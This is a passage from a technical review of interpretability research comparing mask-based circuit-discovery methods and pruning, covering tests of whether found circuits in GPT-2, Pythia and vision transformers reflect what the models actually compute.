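| | Node masks | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| Years | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.044 |
| | Node masks | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer in all three tasks. Node masks gave much smaller circuits with about the same accuracy, but on IOI and pronouns these circuits' predictions were further from the full model's. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful only on the years task, where the node masks kept nine of the 144 heads and about a tenth of the neurons.

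Node masks also take less time and memory to train. On GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues' method needed under six minutes and 6.3 GB, while Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and 33 GB. Their method could also run on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB graphics card. However, a node mask does not show which of the surviving nodes exchange information.

### Compression and circuit discovery compared

The table sets two methods for compression beside three for finding circuits.

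| | Wanda | SparseGPT | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Gao and colleagues' node masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 128 passages of web text | 128 passages of web text | Prompts for one task, each with a corrupted copy | Prompts for one task | Prompts for one task |
| Objective | Preserve each layer's output | Preserve each layer's output | Match the full model's predictions with few edges | Give the full model's answer with few weights and edges, and leave the rest unable to | Reach a target loss with few nodes |
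| What it removes | Single weights | Single weights | Connections between heads and MLP layers | Single weights and connections | Neurons and channels |
| What replaces it | Zero | Zero, with adjustments to other weights | The value from the corrupted prompt | Zero | The average value |
| Do surviving weights change? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| What its sparsity counts | Weights | Weights | Connections | Weights and connections, separately | Nodes |

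The 99.96% edge sparsity in CodeLlama-13B measures how many connections between components were removed, while the 60% weight sparsity that SparseGPT reached on OPT-175B measures how many weights were set to zero. The two percentages are therefore not comparable. Edge Pruning sets no weights to zero, so its CodeLlama circuits have a weight sparsity of 0%. Testing one of these circuits requires running the full 13-billion-weight model on the corrupted prompt to obtain the replacement values. Conversely, a model with 60% of its weights pruned by Wanda has an edge sparsity of 0%, because every head and MLP layer can still read from every earlier one.

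A single edge can also stand for millions of smaller connections. In GPT-2 small, the edge from one MLP layer to the next joins 3,072 neurons to another 3,072, which makes about 9.4 million routes between pairs of neurons. About 456 edges are enough to give every head a query, key and value input, give every MLP layer an input, and carry every component's output towards the final prediction. A circuit with only those edges would have 98.6% edge sparsity but still use all the weights in the transformer layers.

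Edge circuits leave out some components but are still large when measured in weights. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, the Edge Pruning circuit for IOI keeps all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP layers and 82 of its 144 attention heads, which together hold about 86% of the weights in the model's transformer layers.

DiscoGP's weight sparsity can be compared more directly with that of a compressed model, since both count weights. Its IOI circuit has a weight sparsity of 98.2%, far beyond where one-shot pruning ruins a language model. The circuit still picks the right name every time because it only has to choose between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. When Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI and compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's over the whole vocabulary, the KL divergence was 6.69, about 40 times as high as for Edge Pruning.

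## Do the circuits that masks find show what the model actually does?

The circuits that masks find often do not show what the model actually does. A mask search selects circuits by how well they solve a task, and a large network contains so many combinations of parts that some solve the task in a way the full model never does. Drori tested for this in 2026 by applying Gao and colleagues' node masks to small transformers trained on simple stories.

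### Circuits that get the right answer in the wrong way

Drori used three tasks. In the pronoun task, the prompt names one person, as in "when rita went home,", and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". In a simplified version of IOI, the model has to continue "when leo was at the store, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first name. In the third task, the model has to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

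Most of Gao and colleagues' result held up. At the same task loss, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for pronouns and IOI. For punctuation, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable. In one IOI circuit, separate nodes respond to male and female names, and an attention head copies mainly from the start of the prompt, so the first name determines the pronoun.

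Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The model does track gender, so part of the nonsense circuit may be real, but the search must have put together the link from gender to "is" and "when". The search had many possible circuits to draw on, since a network with 10,000 nodes has more than 10^87 different sets of 30, and the task only requires sorting ten names into two groups.

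Circuits for the real tasks can be misleading too. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so their average over the prompt reflects almost only the name. Anyone reading this circuit would miss the step in which the full model locates the name.

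Nodes can also change their meaning when the search removes most of their inputs. Drori gives three examples.

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI, layer 1 | Indicates the first name's gender at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| Punctuation, layer 1 | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not separate questions from statements at the end of a sentence |

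The IOI circuits also failed on new prompts. Drori searched for the circuits using only prompts whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that does not match the second's. When both names have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it cannot have relied on the second name alone.

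Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. The settings and the task were the same in every run, so a researcher who ran the search once could have reached either explanation.

### How layer normalisation helps a mask to cheat

The final layer normalisation divides the stream vector by its size, which amplifies whatever a circuit keeps. Suppose that 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favors the right token, and that the vector's size is 50. After normalisation, their total contribution is 10/50 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps five of these nodes adds only 0.5. But the search has also removed most of what the other nodes write, so the vector might shrink to a size of 2.5. The contribution is then 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so the five nodes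 appear to contribute as much as all 100 did in the full model.

Drori confirmed that the vector entering the final normalisation is smaller in the circuits than in the full model. Removing a single head has the same effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no later component can compensate. The model still recovered part of the head's lost contribution, which only the change in the normalisation's scale could explain.

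To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the sizes it divided by, and reused them in the circuit. With the scale frozen, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the smaller one. Drori had tuned the search once for each model and task and reused the settings in all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference.

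Freezing the scale stops the amplification, but the search can still choose nodes whose effects happen to add up to the right answer. Some published circuits for small tasks may therefore be too small for reasons unrelated to sparse weights.

### Many circuits for one task

If a mask search uncovered the mechanism behind a task, repeated searches should find roughly the same circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this by adding a penalty to DiscoGP's loss for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, this produced two circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both predicted the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two circuits.

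This overlap is twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance. Two random selections of the same sizes from GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges. The real circuits share twice as many even though the search penalized shared edges. Without that penalty, the overlap is much further from chance.

| Search | Edges in each circuit | Shared edges | Expected by chance |
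|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| Without penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |

The two low-overlap circuits also use many of the same components. About 64% of the nodes that appear in either circuit appear in both, but random selections of the same sizes would give about 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how the components are connected, and most of the edges they share are in the early layers.

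Twenty searches with the penalty gave circuits averaging 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty, though twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The twenty circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, about half of what random selection would give. The search therefore selects some edges far more often than chance would, but the circuits it finds still differ widely from run to run.

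#### The three-edge circuit

The 11 common edges alone solved more than 90% of the IOI prompts. An exhaustive search among them found three edges that solved 86.7%. These connect the input to the first MLP layer, that layer to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and that head directly to the output.

Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no query or key signal that varies between tokens, so it attends equally to all of them. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the smallest circuit for IOI gets its answer from a head that lowers the logit of the right answer in the full model.

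Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%, worse than guessing. Without any of the three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mix of prompts. It did find good circuits without them when the two orders of names ("Mary and John" and "John and Mary") were treated as separate tasks. IOI may therefore involve more than one computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard methods for averaging over all the examples of a task without checking whether the model processes them in the same way.

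### Does the model hold many mechanisms, or does the search assemble them?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the model has many mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal use, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. But the results would be explained at least as well if the search assembled each circuit from parts that do something else in the full model.

One reason is that, without the first circuit's 1,158 edges, the rest of the model gets 46% of the prompts right, although it still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The test is not quite neutral, since DiscoGP's loss rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail.

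The circuits found also depend heavily on the search's objective. With Edge Pruning's usual objective of matching the full model's predictions, IOI circuits from different random starts shared at least 34% of their combined edges. When the objective was only to get the task right, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%, while accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. The looser objective allows more circuits, as one would expect if many of them are products of the search.

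The paper also gives a mathematical argument that many circuits exist. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, and there are enough possible sets of edges, then some pair of sets with little overlap must have nearly the same total effect. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that the edges' effects add up. Its counting step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model. Such matches would exist even if the model used neither circuit.

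A third possibility is that the model has one mechanism and each search returns a slightly different part of it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three from a mixed control.

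Circuits from different samples of the same band shared about 80% of their combined edges in the smallest model but only 39% in the largest. Each circuit nevertheless worked about as well on another sample as on its own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition had 0% accuracy by themselves. The shared part included many previous-token and induction heads, which other researchers had linked to copying.

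This points to a stable core surrounded by interchangeable extras. The evidence comes from copying and from a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, so it does not settle whether IOI has such a core. The 11 edges common to all twenty IOI circuits may not be one, because the three that work best among them seem to misuse a negative name mover.

### Stricter tests

The simplest remedy is to make ablation less destructive. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, Drori's pronoun circuits grew to about 100 nodes, which is a lot to interpret for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

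#### Removing parts in any combination

A mask normally removes everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide parts that matter. Suppose one excluded node adds 3 to the correct token's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both doesn't change the logit, so the search can exclude both from the circuit, even though removing only one would change it by 3. A stricter test removes different subsets of the excluded parts, chosen either at random (stochastic ablation) or to do the most damage (adversarial ablation).

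Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tried this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each reading one direction of its input and writing one direction of its output. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the pieces responsible, once with an ordinary mask and once while training against random and adversarial removals.

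| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability of "her", worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit omits the pieces that hold back competing predictions, so it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. It still looks convincing because one route carries forward the information that "princess" is female, the other responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely, and the circuit also works for "The lady lost". A 14-piece circuit trained only against random removals also failed the adversarial test, falling below 0.0005.

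Another prompt shows that the adversarial test can detect a real dependence that an ordinary mask hides. After "< u , v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the output of layer 1, the first attention layer involved, to the stream at "v" cuts this to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same kind of pieces from their 158-piece circuit, the probability was still almost 1 under the ordinary mask, but it fell to 0.021 under adversarial removal, close to the full model's 0.015.

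They expect the same weakness in most circuits found with masks, though they tested only circuits made from their own pieces. The adversarial test also has a problem, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise in parts that normally do nothing. Their full decomposition had a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. They have no firm rule for how much robustness a good explanation needs.

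#### Testing the explanation itself

Causal scrubbing tests a person's explanation of a circuit. If a node represents only the gender of the first name, as claimed, then replacing its value on a prompt about Leo with its value on a prompt about Sam should not change the model's answer. If the answer changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Drori considers this approach promising but possibly too strict.

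As a simpler check, Drori also found the 20 or so nodes whose individual removal hurt the full model most and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. However, the missing nodes were often active on nearly all text and may only keep activations in their usual range. An explanation of how the model does a task could reasonably leave such nodes out, so a low score is hard to interpret.

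Testing a circuit on new inputs takes less work, and the most useful inputs are those for which two plausible explanations predict different outputs. Drori's same-gender prompts, for example, exposed circuits that relied on the second name. But passing such a test is not enough to establish that a circuit does what the model does, as the six-piece circuit's success with "The lady lost" shows.

Repeating the search helps separate stable edges from accidental ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the edges chosen in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They also recommend testing exactly the edges the search selected, whereas many studies restore all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, which raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

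### What masks can still tell a reader

A mask circuit is good evidence that certain parts are enough to produce a behavior under one kind of ablation, which can narrow down where to look. The six pieces in the small "her" circuit correspond almost exactly to the two strongest routes in the 150-piece circuit, so the ordinary mask found a real part of the mechanism but left out most of the rest.

Comparing the number of nodes in a circuit with a control can also help show whether the circuit reflects what the model does. Drori's nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which suggests that the search benefits from structure the model already has. If a circuit for a real task were no smaller than the one for its nonsense counterpart, there would be little reason to trust it.

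The fault in Drori's results lies in the search for circuits, so they don't show that weight-sparse models are unreadable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by removing one MLP weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. A language model then wrote a short rule for where that weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In Drori's models, the rules held up for 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% of those in the dense one.

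## Does a pruned model have simpler circuits than the dense one?

Pruning leaves a model's circuits with far fewer weights, but probably no fewer nodes. The fullest evidence comes from Zhang, who pruned vision transformers trained to classify images, using Wanda and magnitude pruning, then compared their circuits for 100 image classes with those of the dense model. Vision transformers have the same kinds of attention and MLP layers as language models but take image patches instead of text tokens.

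Much of the hope for simpler circuits comes from Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. However, those models were sparse from the start, and the comparison counts weights instead of nodes. Older studies of pruned image classifiers, such as Frankle and Bau's, examined individual units rather than circuits.

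### Counting weights and counting nodes

A circuit can lose weights in pruning even while it gains nodes. Suppose a dense circuit has 50 nodes in each of two layers, and every node in the first layer connects to every node in the second, giving 2,500 weights. At 70% sparsity, a circuit with 60 nodes in each layer would have 1,080 weights, less than half as many. The pruned circuit would need 83% more nodes than the dense one to have as many weights.

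In the first version of Zhang's paper, from March 2026, pruning to 70% sparsity shrank circuits from 32.4% to 12.9% of the dense model's weights but expanded them from 29.0% to 41.6% of its nodes. The reported score for accuracy and compactness combined, where higher is better, rose from 0.60 to 0.78. That score was calculated from the share of weights, but the paper's formula calls for the share of nodes. Using nodes, the score would have fallen from about 0.63 to 0.52.

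The March version attributed the growth to "representation spreading", the idea that each neuron can do less after pruning, so the model distributes its computation over more of them. The current version keeps the main conclusion that sparser weights do not bring simpler circuits. With better controls, however, the growth at 70% sparsity drops from 12.6 percentage points to less than one, and a separate test found no sign of spreading at that sparsity.

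### The controls

The main model, DeiT-III B/16, has 84.9 million weights in its transformer blocks and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and then trained the remaining weights for two passes through the training images, either on the correct labels or by distillation from the dense model. The dense model classifies 83.7% of test images correctly. After pruning with Wanda and training on labels, accuracy was 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

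The circuit search uses node masks much like those of Gao and colleagues. The model has 74,160 nodes, which include MLP neurons, the channels that layers read and write, and each head's query, key and value. For each class, such as zebras, the search looks for a small set of nodes that can separate that class from all other classes while the remaining nodes stay at their average values.

#### A finetuned dense model

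Recovery training changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned the dense model on the labels. Its accuracy fell to 81.6%, and it gave the same answer as the original on 90.0% of images. The model pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda and then distilled agreed with the original slightly more often, on 90.7% of images.

Comparing the pruned model with a finetuned dense model helps separate the effects of pruning from those of finetuning. One measure scores how well the most influential neurons in the last block distinguish their class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original dense model, 0.773 in the finetuned dense model, and 0.791 in the model pruned to 70% and trained on labels. Finetuning caused the drop, and pruning slightly reduced it. In a second model, DeiT-B, pruning made the drop slightly larger.

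#### Matched faithfulness

A fair comparison needs equally faithful circuits, but the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree is a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose half of 100 test images show zebras, but a heavily pruned model labels only 30 images as zebras. A useless circuit that always outputs "not a zebra" will agree with the model on the other 70.

Zhang therefore uses Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

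κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which circuit and model agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the zebra example both are 0.7, so κ is 0. For each class, the circuits are compared at the highest κ that every model's circuit can reach, with each circuit cut down to the fewest nodes that reach it. This κ averages 0.69 across the classes. Matching on simple agreement instead understates the size of the distilled 90%-sparse model's circuits, giving 14.2% of the nodes rather than 15.9%.

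#### The model's own decisions

A circuit search that rewards correct labels can construct a rule the model does not use, as Drori's nonsense task showed for language models. Zhang ran a similar check by searching for circuits that assign images of an unrelated class to the target class. These circuits were right on 92.9% of new images, using 19.0% of the dense model's nodes. In the 90%-sparse model, circuits trained on the real labels distinguished their class with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the whole model.

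The main comparison therefore trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decision about each image, whether or not that decision is correct.

#### Limited layer-normalisation scaling

Drori stopped layer normalisation from amplifying a circuit's few nodes by fixing the scale at the full model's value. When Zhang tried the same, training became unstable and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. The final method divides by

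max(s_full, s_circuit)

where s_full is the standard deviation of the vector's entries in the full model and s_circuit is the standard deviation in the circuit. Removing nodes can then no longer make the remaining signals larger than they would be in the full model.

This choice affects the result. On 20 classes, with the limit, the distilled models' circuits were 0.77 points larger than the dense model's at 70% sparsity and 0.29 points larger at 90%. Without the limit, they were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller, though neither of these reductions was statistically clear.

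Even the order of the training images affects the measured difference in circuit size. When the search processed all the images of the class before the others, the distilled 90%-sparse model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.46 points. The main results below use shuffled images.

### What pruning changed

The dense model's circuits contain 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,100. The table compares the other models with it.

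| Model and recovery training | Same answer as dense model | Weight modularity | Change in circuit size (points) | Extra nodes per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, labels | 90.0% | 0.27 | +0.24 | 180 |
| Wanda 70%, labels | 87.8% | 0.54 | +0.75 | 560 |
| Wanda 70%, distillation | 90.7% | 0.55 | +0.57 | 420 |
| Magnitude 70%, labels | 88.5% | 0.48 | +2.12 | 1,570 |
| Wanda 90%, labels | 65.1% | 1.03 | +0.72 | 530 |
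| Wanda 90%, distillation | 67.0% | 1.03 | +0.84 | 620 |

#### Modules in the weights

Weight modularity measures how cleanly the weights of an MLP layer split into separate groups. Zhang treats the layer's neurons and channels as points in a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, and divides the graph into 12 clusters. Zhang then calculates the share of each cluster's connection strength that leads outside the cluster, and adds up the 12 shares. The modularity score is the same total for randomly shuffled weights minus this total.

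The score was 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 after Wanda pruning to 70% and 1.03 at 90%. Spread over 12 clusters, even a score of 1.03 means the average cluster sends only about nine percentage points less of its connection strength outside itself than it would by chance.

Up to 70% sparsity, the increase comes from the positions of the zeros. If the comparison shuffles only the surviving weights and leaves the zeros in place, the score stays at about 0.33 from 10% to 70% sparsity, then rises to 0.48 at 90%.

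The clusters also do not seem to correspond to separate jobs. If pruning had divided the model by subject, the overlap between two bird circuits should have grown relative to the overlap between a bird circuit and a vehicle circuit. In the dense model, circuits for classes in the same subject group overlap more than circuits for classes in different groups, by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruning changed that difference by 0.001 or less. It also slightly increased the number of nodes that appear in at least 90% of the circuits.

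#### Weights and nodes in the circuits

The dense model's circuits hold 22.8% of its weights, or roughly 19 million each. Circuits in the pruned models hold about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity (around 6 million) and about a ninth as many at 90% (around 2 million), which is still far too many to read.

The pruned models' circuits are smaller only because the models have fewer weights. Pruning removed about the same proportion of weights from the circuits as from the rest of the model. As a share of the surviving weights, the pruned models' circuits are 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points larger than the dense model's.

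The circuits in the four models pruned with Wanda needed 4% to 6% more nodes than those in the dense model, and the increase was statistically clear in each. Finetuning alone accounts for part of this increase. The label-trained model at 70% sparsity needed 0.58 points more than the finetuned dense model.

Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 14%, although the resulting model was almost as accurate as the one pruned with Wanda (80.3% against 80.4%). Recovery training can therefore bring models pruned by different methods to similar accuracy while their circuits still differ. In DeiT-B, too, circuits grew more under magnitude pruning (3.75 points) than under Wanda (1.46 points).

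Zhang found equally faithful circuits in the dense model that used 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes by penalizing size more strongly, so the circuits above are not the smallest possible. The pruned models still needed more nodes than the dense model at each of the three penalties tested. With the penalty that gave each model its smallest circuit, the dense model needed 9.2% of the nodes, and the distilled models needed 1.3 percentage points more at 70% sparsity and 3.3 more at 90%. Only the difference at 90% was statistically clear.

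### Could fragility explain the growth?

A circuit has to perform the task with every other node fixed at its average value, so its measured size depends on how well the model tolerates this ablation as well as on how many nodes it uses for the task. Suppose a dense and a pruned model recognise zebras in the same way, using the same 10,000 nodes. If the dense model still works when all its other nodes are ablated, but the pruned model needs 600 of its other nodes to keep its activations in a normal range, the search will find a larger circuit in the pruned model.

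Pruned models are more fragile than dense ones. When Zhang replaced randomly chosen nodes in DeiT-B with their averages, the dense model kept 58% of its accuracy, while the distilled models kept 35% at 70% sparsity and 7% at 90%.

Fragility cannot explain every difference in circuit size, though. In DeiT-III, the models that Wanda and magnitude pruning reduced to 70% lost the same accuracy under random ablation, but magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits far more than Wanda did.

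A second kind of ablation helps separate the two explanations. It gives each removed node the value it has in the full model on an image from another class, rather than an average value. The table shows how much circuit size grows for the distilled models on 20 classes.

| Sparsity | Average values | Values from another image |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.70 points | +1.09 points |
| 90% | +1.46 points | +0.18 points |

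At 70% sparsity the growth remains, so it does not depend on mean ablation. At 90% it almost disappears and the remaining difference is not statistically clear, so mean ablation probably caused much of the growth at that level.

Zhang also tested the spreading explanation by training simple classifiers to recognise a class from a few neurons. In early layers, classifiers using eight neurons scored about the same after Wanda pruning to 70% sparsity (0.880) as in the finetuned dense model (0.884), on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Scores in later layers did not change. At 90% sparsity, the early-layer score fell to 0.857, so some information about the classes had been lost or spread out.

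We can be fairly confident that pruning did not reduce the number of nodes the model needs. The evidence that pruning increased the number is weaker, because the increase is small and depends on how the search handles ablation and layer normalisation.

### Putting the pruned weights back

The circuits would matter little if they had no bearing on how the model works. Zhang tested this by checking whether a class's circuit in the dense model shows which pruned weights the class needed:

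1. Find the circuit for one class in the dense model.
2. Prune the model to 70% sparsity in one pass, with no recovery training.
3. Restore the original values of pruned weights that connect two nodes in the circuit. On average the test restores 73% of them, or about 3 million weights.
4. Measure how much of the damage to that class this undoes, using the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer.

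Restoring these weights undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and raised average accuracy on the 100 classes from 70% to 84%. The controls restored weights from other places:

| Pruned weights restored | Damage undone |
|---|---|
| Inside the class's own circuit | 93% |
| Inside other classes' circuits | At most 42% |
| Inside random sets of nodes | At most 22% |
| Outside the circuit, with similar pruning scores | 8% |

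The last control, a stricter check, restored equal numbers of weights from inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and with similar Wanda scores. Restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage and worked better than restoring those outside it in all 100 classes. Wanda's score therefore misses much of what makes a weight important to a particular class, as expected of a score that averages over all the calibration images.

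Wanda's score can also identify useful weights without a circuit. Computing it on images of the class alone and restoring the highest-scoring pruned weights undid 65% of the damage, but using the circuit did better in 92 of the 100 classes. Using the circuit also caused few extra false positives, raising the share of other images that the model assigned to the class by only 0.1 percentage points.

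Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. Simpler measures, such as how confidently the dense model recognises a class, predict much of the same loss. Adding circuit size to these measures clearly improved predictions for new classes only under magnitude pruning.

The restoration test makes the size comparison more credible because it shows that the search finds nodes the dense model depends on. It does not show that the circuits are readable, since even the successful repair involves millions of weights and nobody has explained what they do together.

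### Do the results carry over to language models?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a language model pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda. The nearest studies measure something else:

- Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed whole heads and neurons from GPT-2 and measured the damage to the known IOI circuit, without searching for the smallest circuit in each pruned model.
- *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines Wanda-pruned language models through sparse autoencoders, so it concerns features and not the size of circuits.
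- Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote weight matrices in GPT-2 and Qwen models as products of two sparse matrices. This gave circuits with fewer weights, but it did so by creating new units, which pruning does not do.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2's attention patterns sparse. Accounting for 90% of the effect between two features then took 3.4 times fewer attention heads on average. Further training can therefore reduce the number of units involved, but this method targets attention patterns instead of weights.

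The basic result about weights should carry over to language models, because Wanda removes the same fraction of weights from every row of a weight matrix. There is no obvious reason for the number of nodes in a circuit to fall, since neither Wanda nor SparseGPT favors concentrating a task in fewer neurons.

The small growth in nodes is a much less certain guide to language models. Recognising a zebra may draw on many kinds of visual evidence, while IOI depends on a few steps that particular heads carry out. Pruning could break one of those steps and force the model to use another route, which might need more nodes or fewer. With recovery training, the image classifier lost only about three points of accuracy at 70% sparsity, whereas Wanda without it ruins Llama 2 7B at that level. A circuit from a language model this damaged could be small only because the model no longer does the task well.

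A fair test could start with a language model pruned to 50% sparsity that still solves the indirect object identification (IOI) task. It would find equally faithful circuits in the dense and pruned models and compare how many nodes and weights each contains. If the pruned model had recovery training, the dense model would need the same training. The test would take little compute, since Haider and colleagues' node masks train in minutes on GPT-2 small.

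## What does pruning do to a circuit already known in the dense model?

Removing heads or neurons from a language model can erase a known circuit, or leave all of its heads in place but make them favour the wrong answer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found both failures in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small. They count the circuit as working if it favours the correct name, "Mary", and as failed if it favours neither name or favours "John", which occurs twice in the prompt.

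They made 12 pruned copies of the model, without recovery training. Each copy lost 30%, 50% or 70% of either its attention heads or its MLP neurons, chosen by weight size or at random. The size criterion ranks all heads in the model by the norm of their query weights and all neurons by the norm of their input weights.

These percentages count heads or neurons, not weights. MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in GPT-2's transformer layers, so removing 30% of the neurons deletes about 17 million weights, while removing 30% of the heads deletes about 8.5 million.

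### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits the model's preference for one name over the other into contributions from individual components. It works because the residual stream is a sum of everything the components have written, and the final matrix is linear. If c_i is what component i writes at the last token, its contribution is

a_i = (u_Mary − u_John) · c_i / s

where u_Mary and u_John are the final matrix's vectors for the two names and s is the scale of the last layer normalisation. A positive value favours "Mary". With s fixed at the value from the same run, the contributions add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant.

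The method measures only each component's direct contribution to the output. In dense GPT-2, the name movers contribute 3.58 logits and the induction heads contribute −0.09, although the name movers depend on a signal from the induction heads.

### Erasure and inversion

The table gives IOI accuracy, with the mean logit difference in brackets. The dense model scores 94.8% (2.94), and guessing between the two names would score 50%. The last column gives perplexity on simple stories, which is 11.5 for the dense model.

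| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | Perplexity at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by size | 51.4% (0.20) | 45.7% (−0.20) | 47.9% (−0.11) | 23.4 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% (−0.71) | 31.0% (−0.59) | 41.6% (−0.24) | 140.1 |
| Neurons, by size | 17.7% (−2.48) | 33.7% (−1.32) | 42.2% (−0.69) | 74.6 |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% (−0.90) | 38.2% (−0.50) | 47.9% (−0.04) | 102.1 |

Removing heads by the norm of their query weights erased the circuit and left accuracy near chance. At 30% pruning, 10 of the 26 circuit heads were gone, and the name movers kept only 9% of their contribution. At 50%, the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers contributed nothing, so the backups could not take over from the name movers. The norm of a head's query weights reflects how the head selects where to attend and doesn't measure what it writes, so there was little reason to expect this criterion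 to spare heads that matter to the output.

Removing 30% of the neurons by size left all 26 heads untouched, yet the model chose the wrong name more than four times out of five. The next table shows where that preference came from, in logits. The last row before the total covers all other heads, the MLP layers and the initial token vector.

| Component | Dense | Half the heads removed by size | 30% of neurons removed by size |
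|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | 0 | +0.48 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −0.17 | −1.42 |
| Logit difference | +2.94 | −0.20 | −2.48 |

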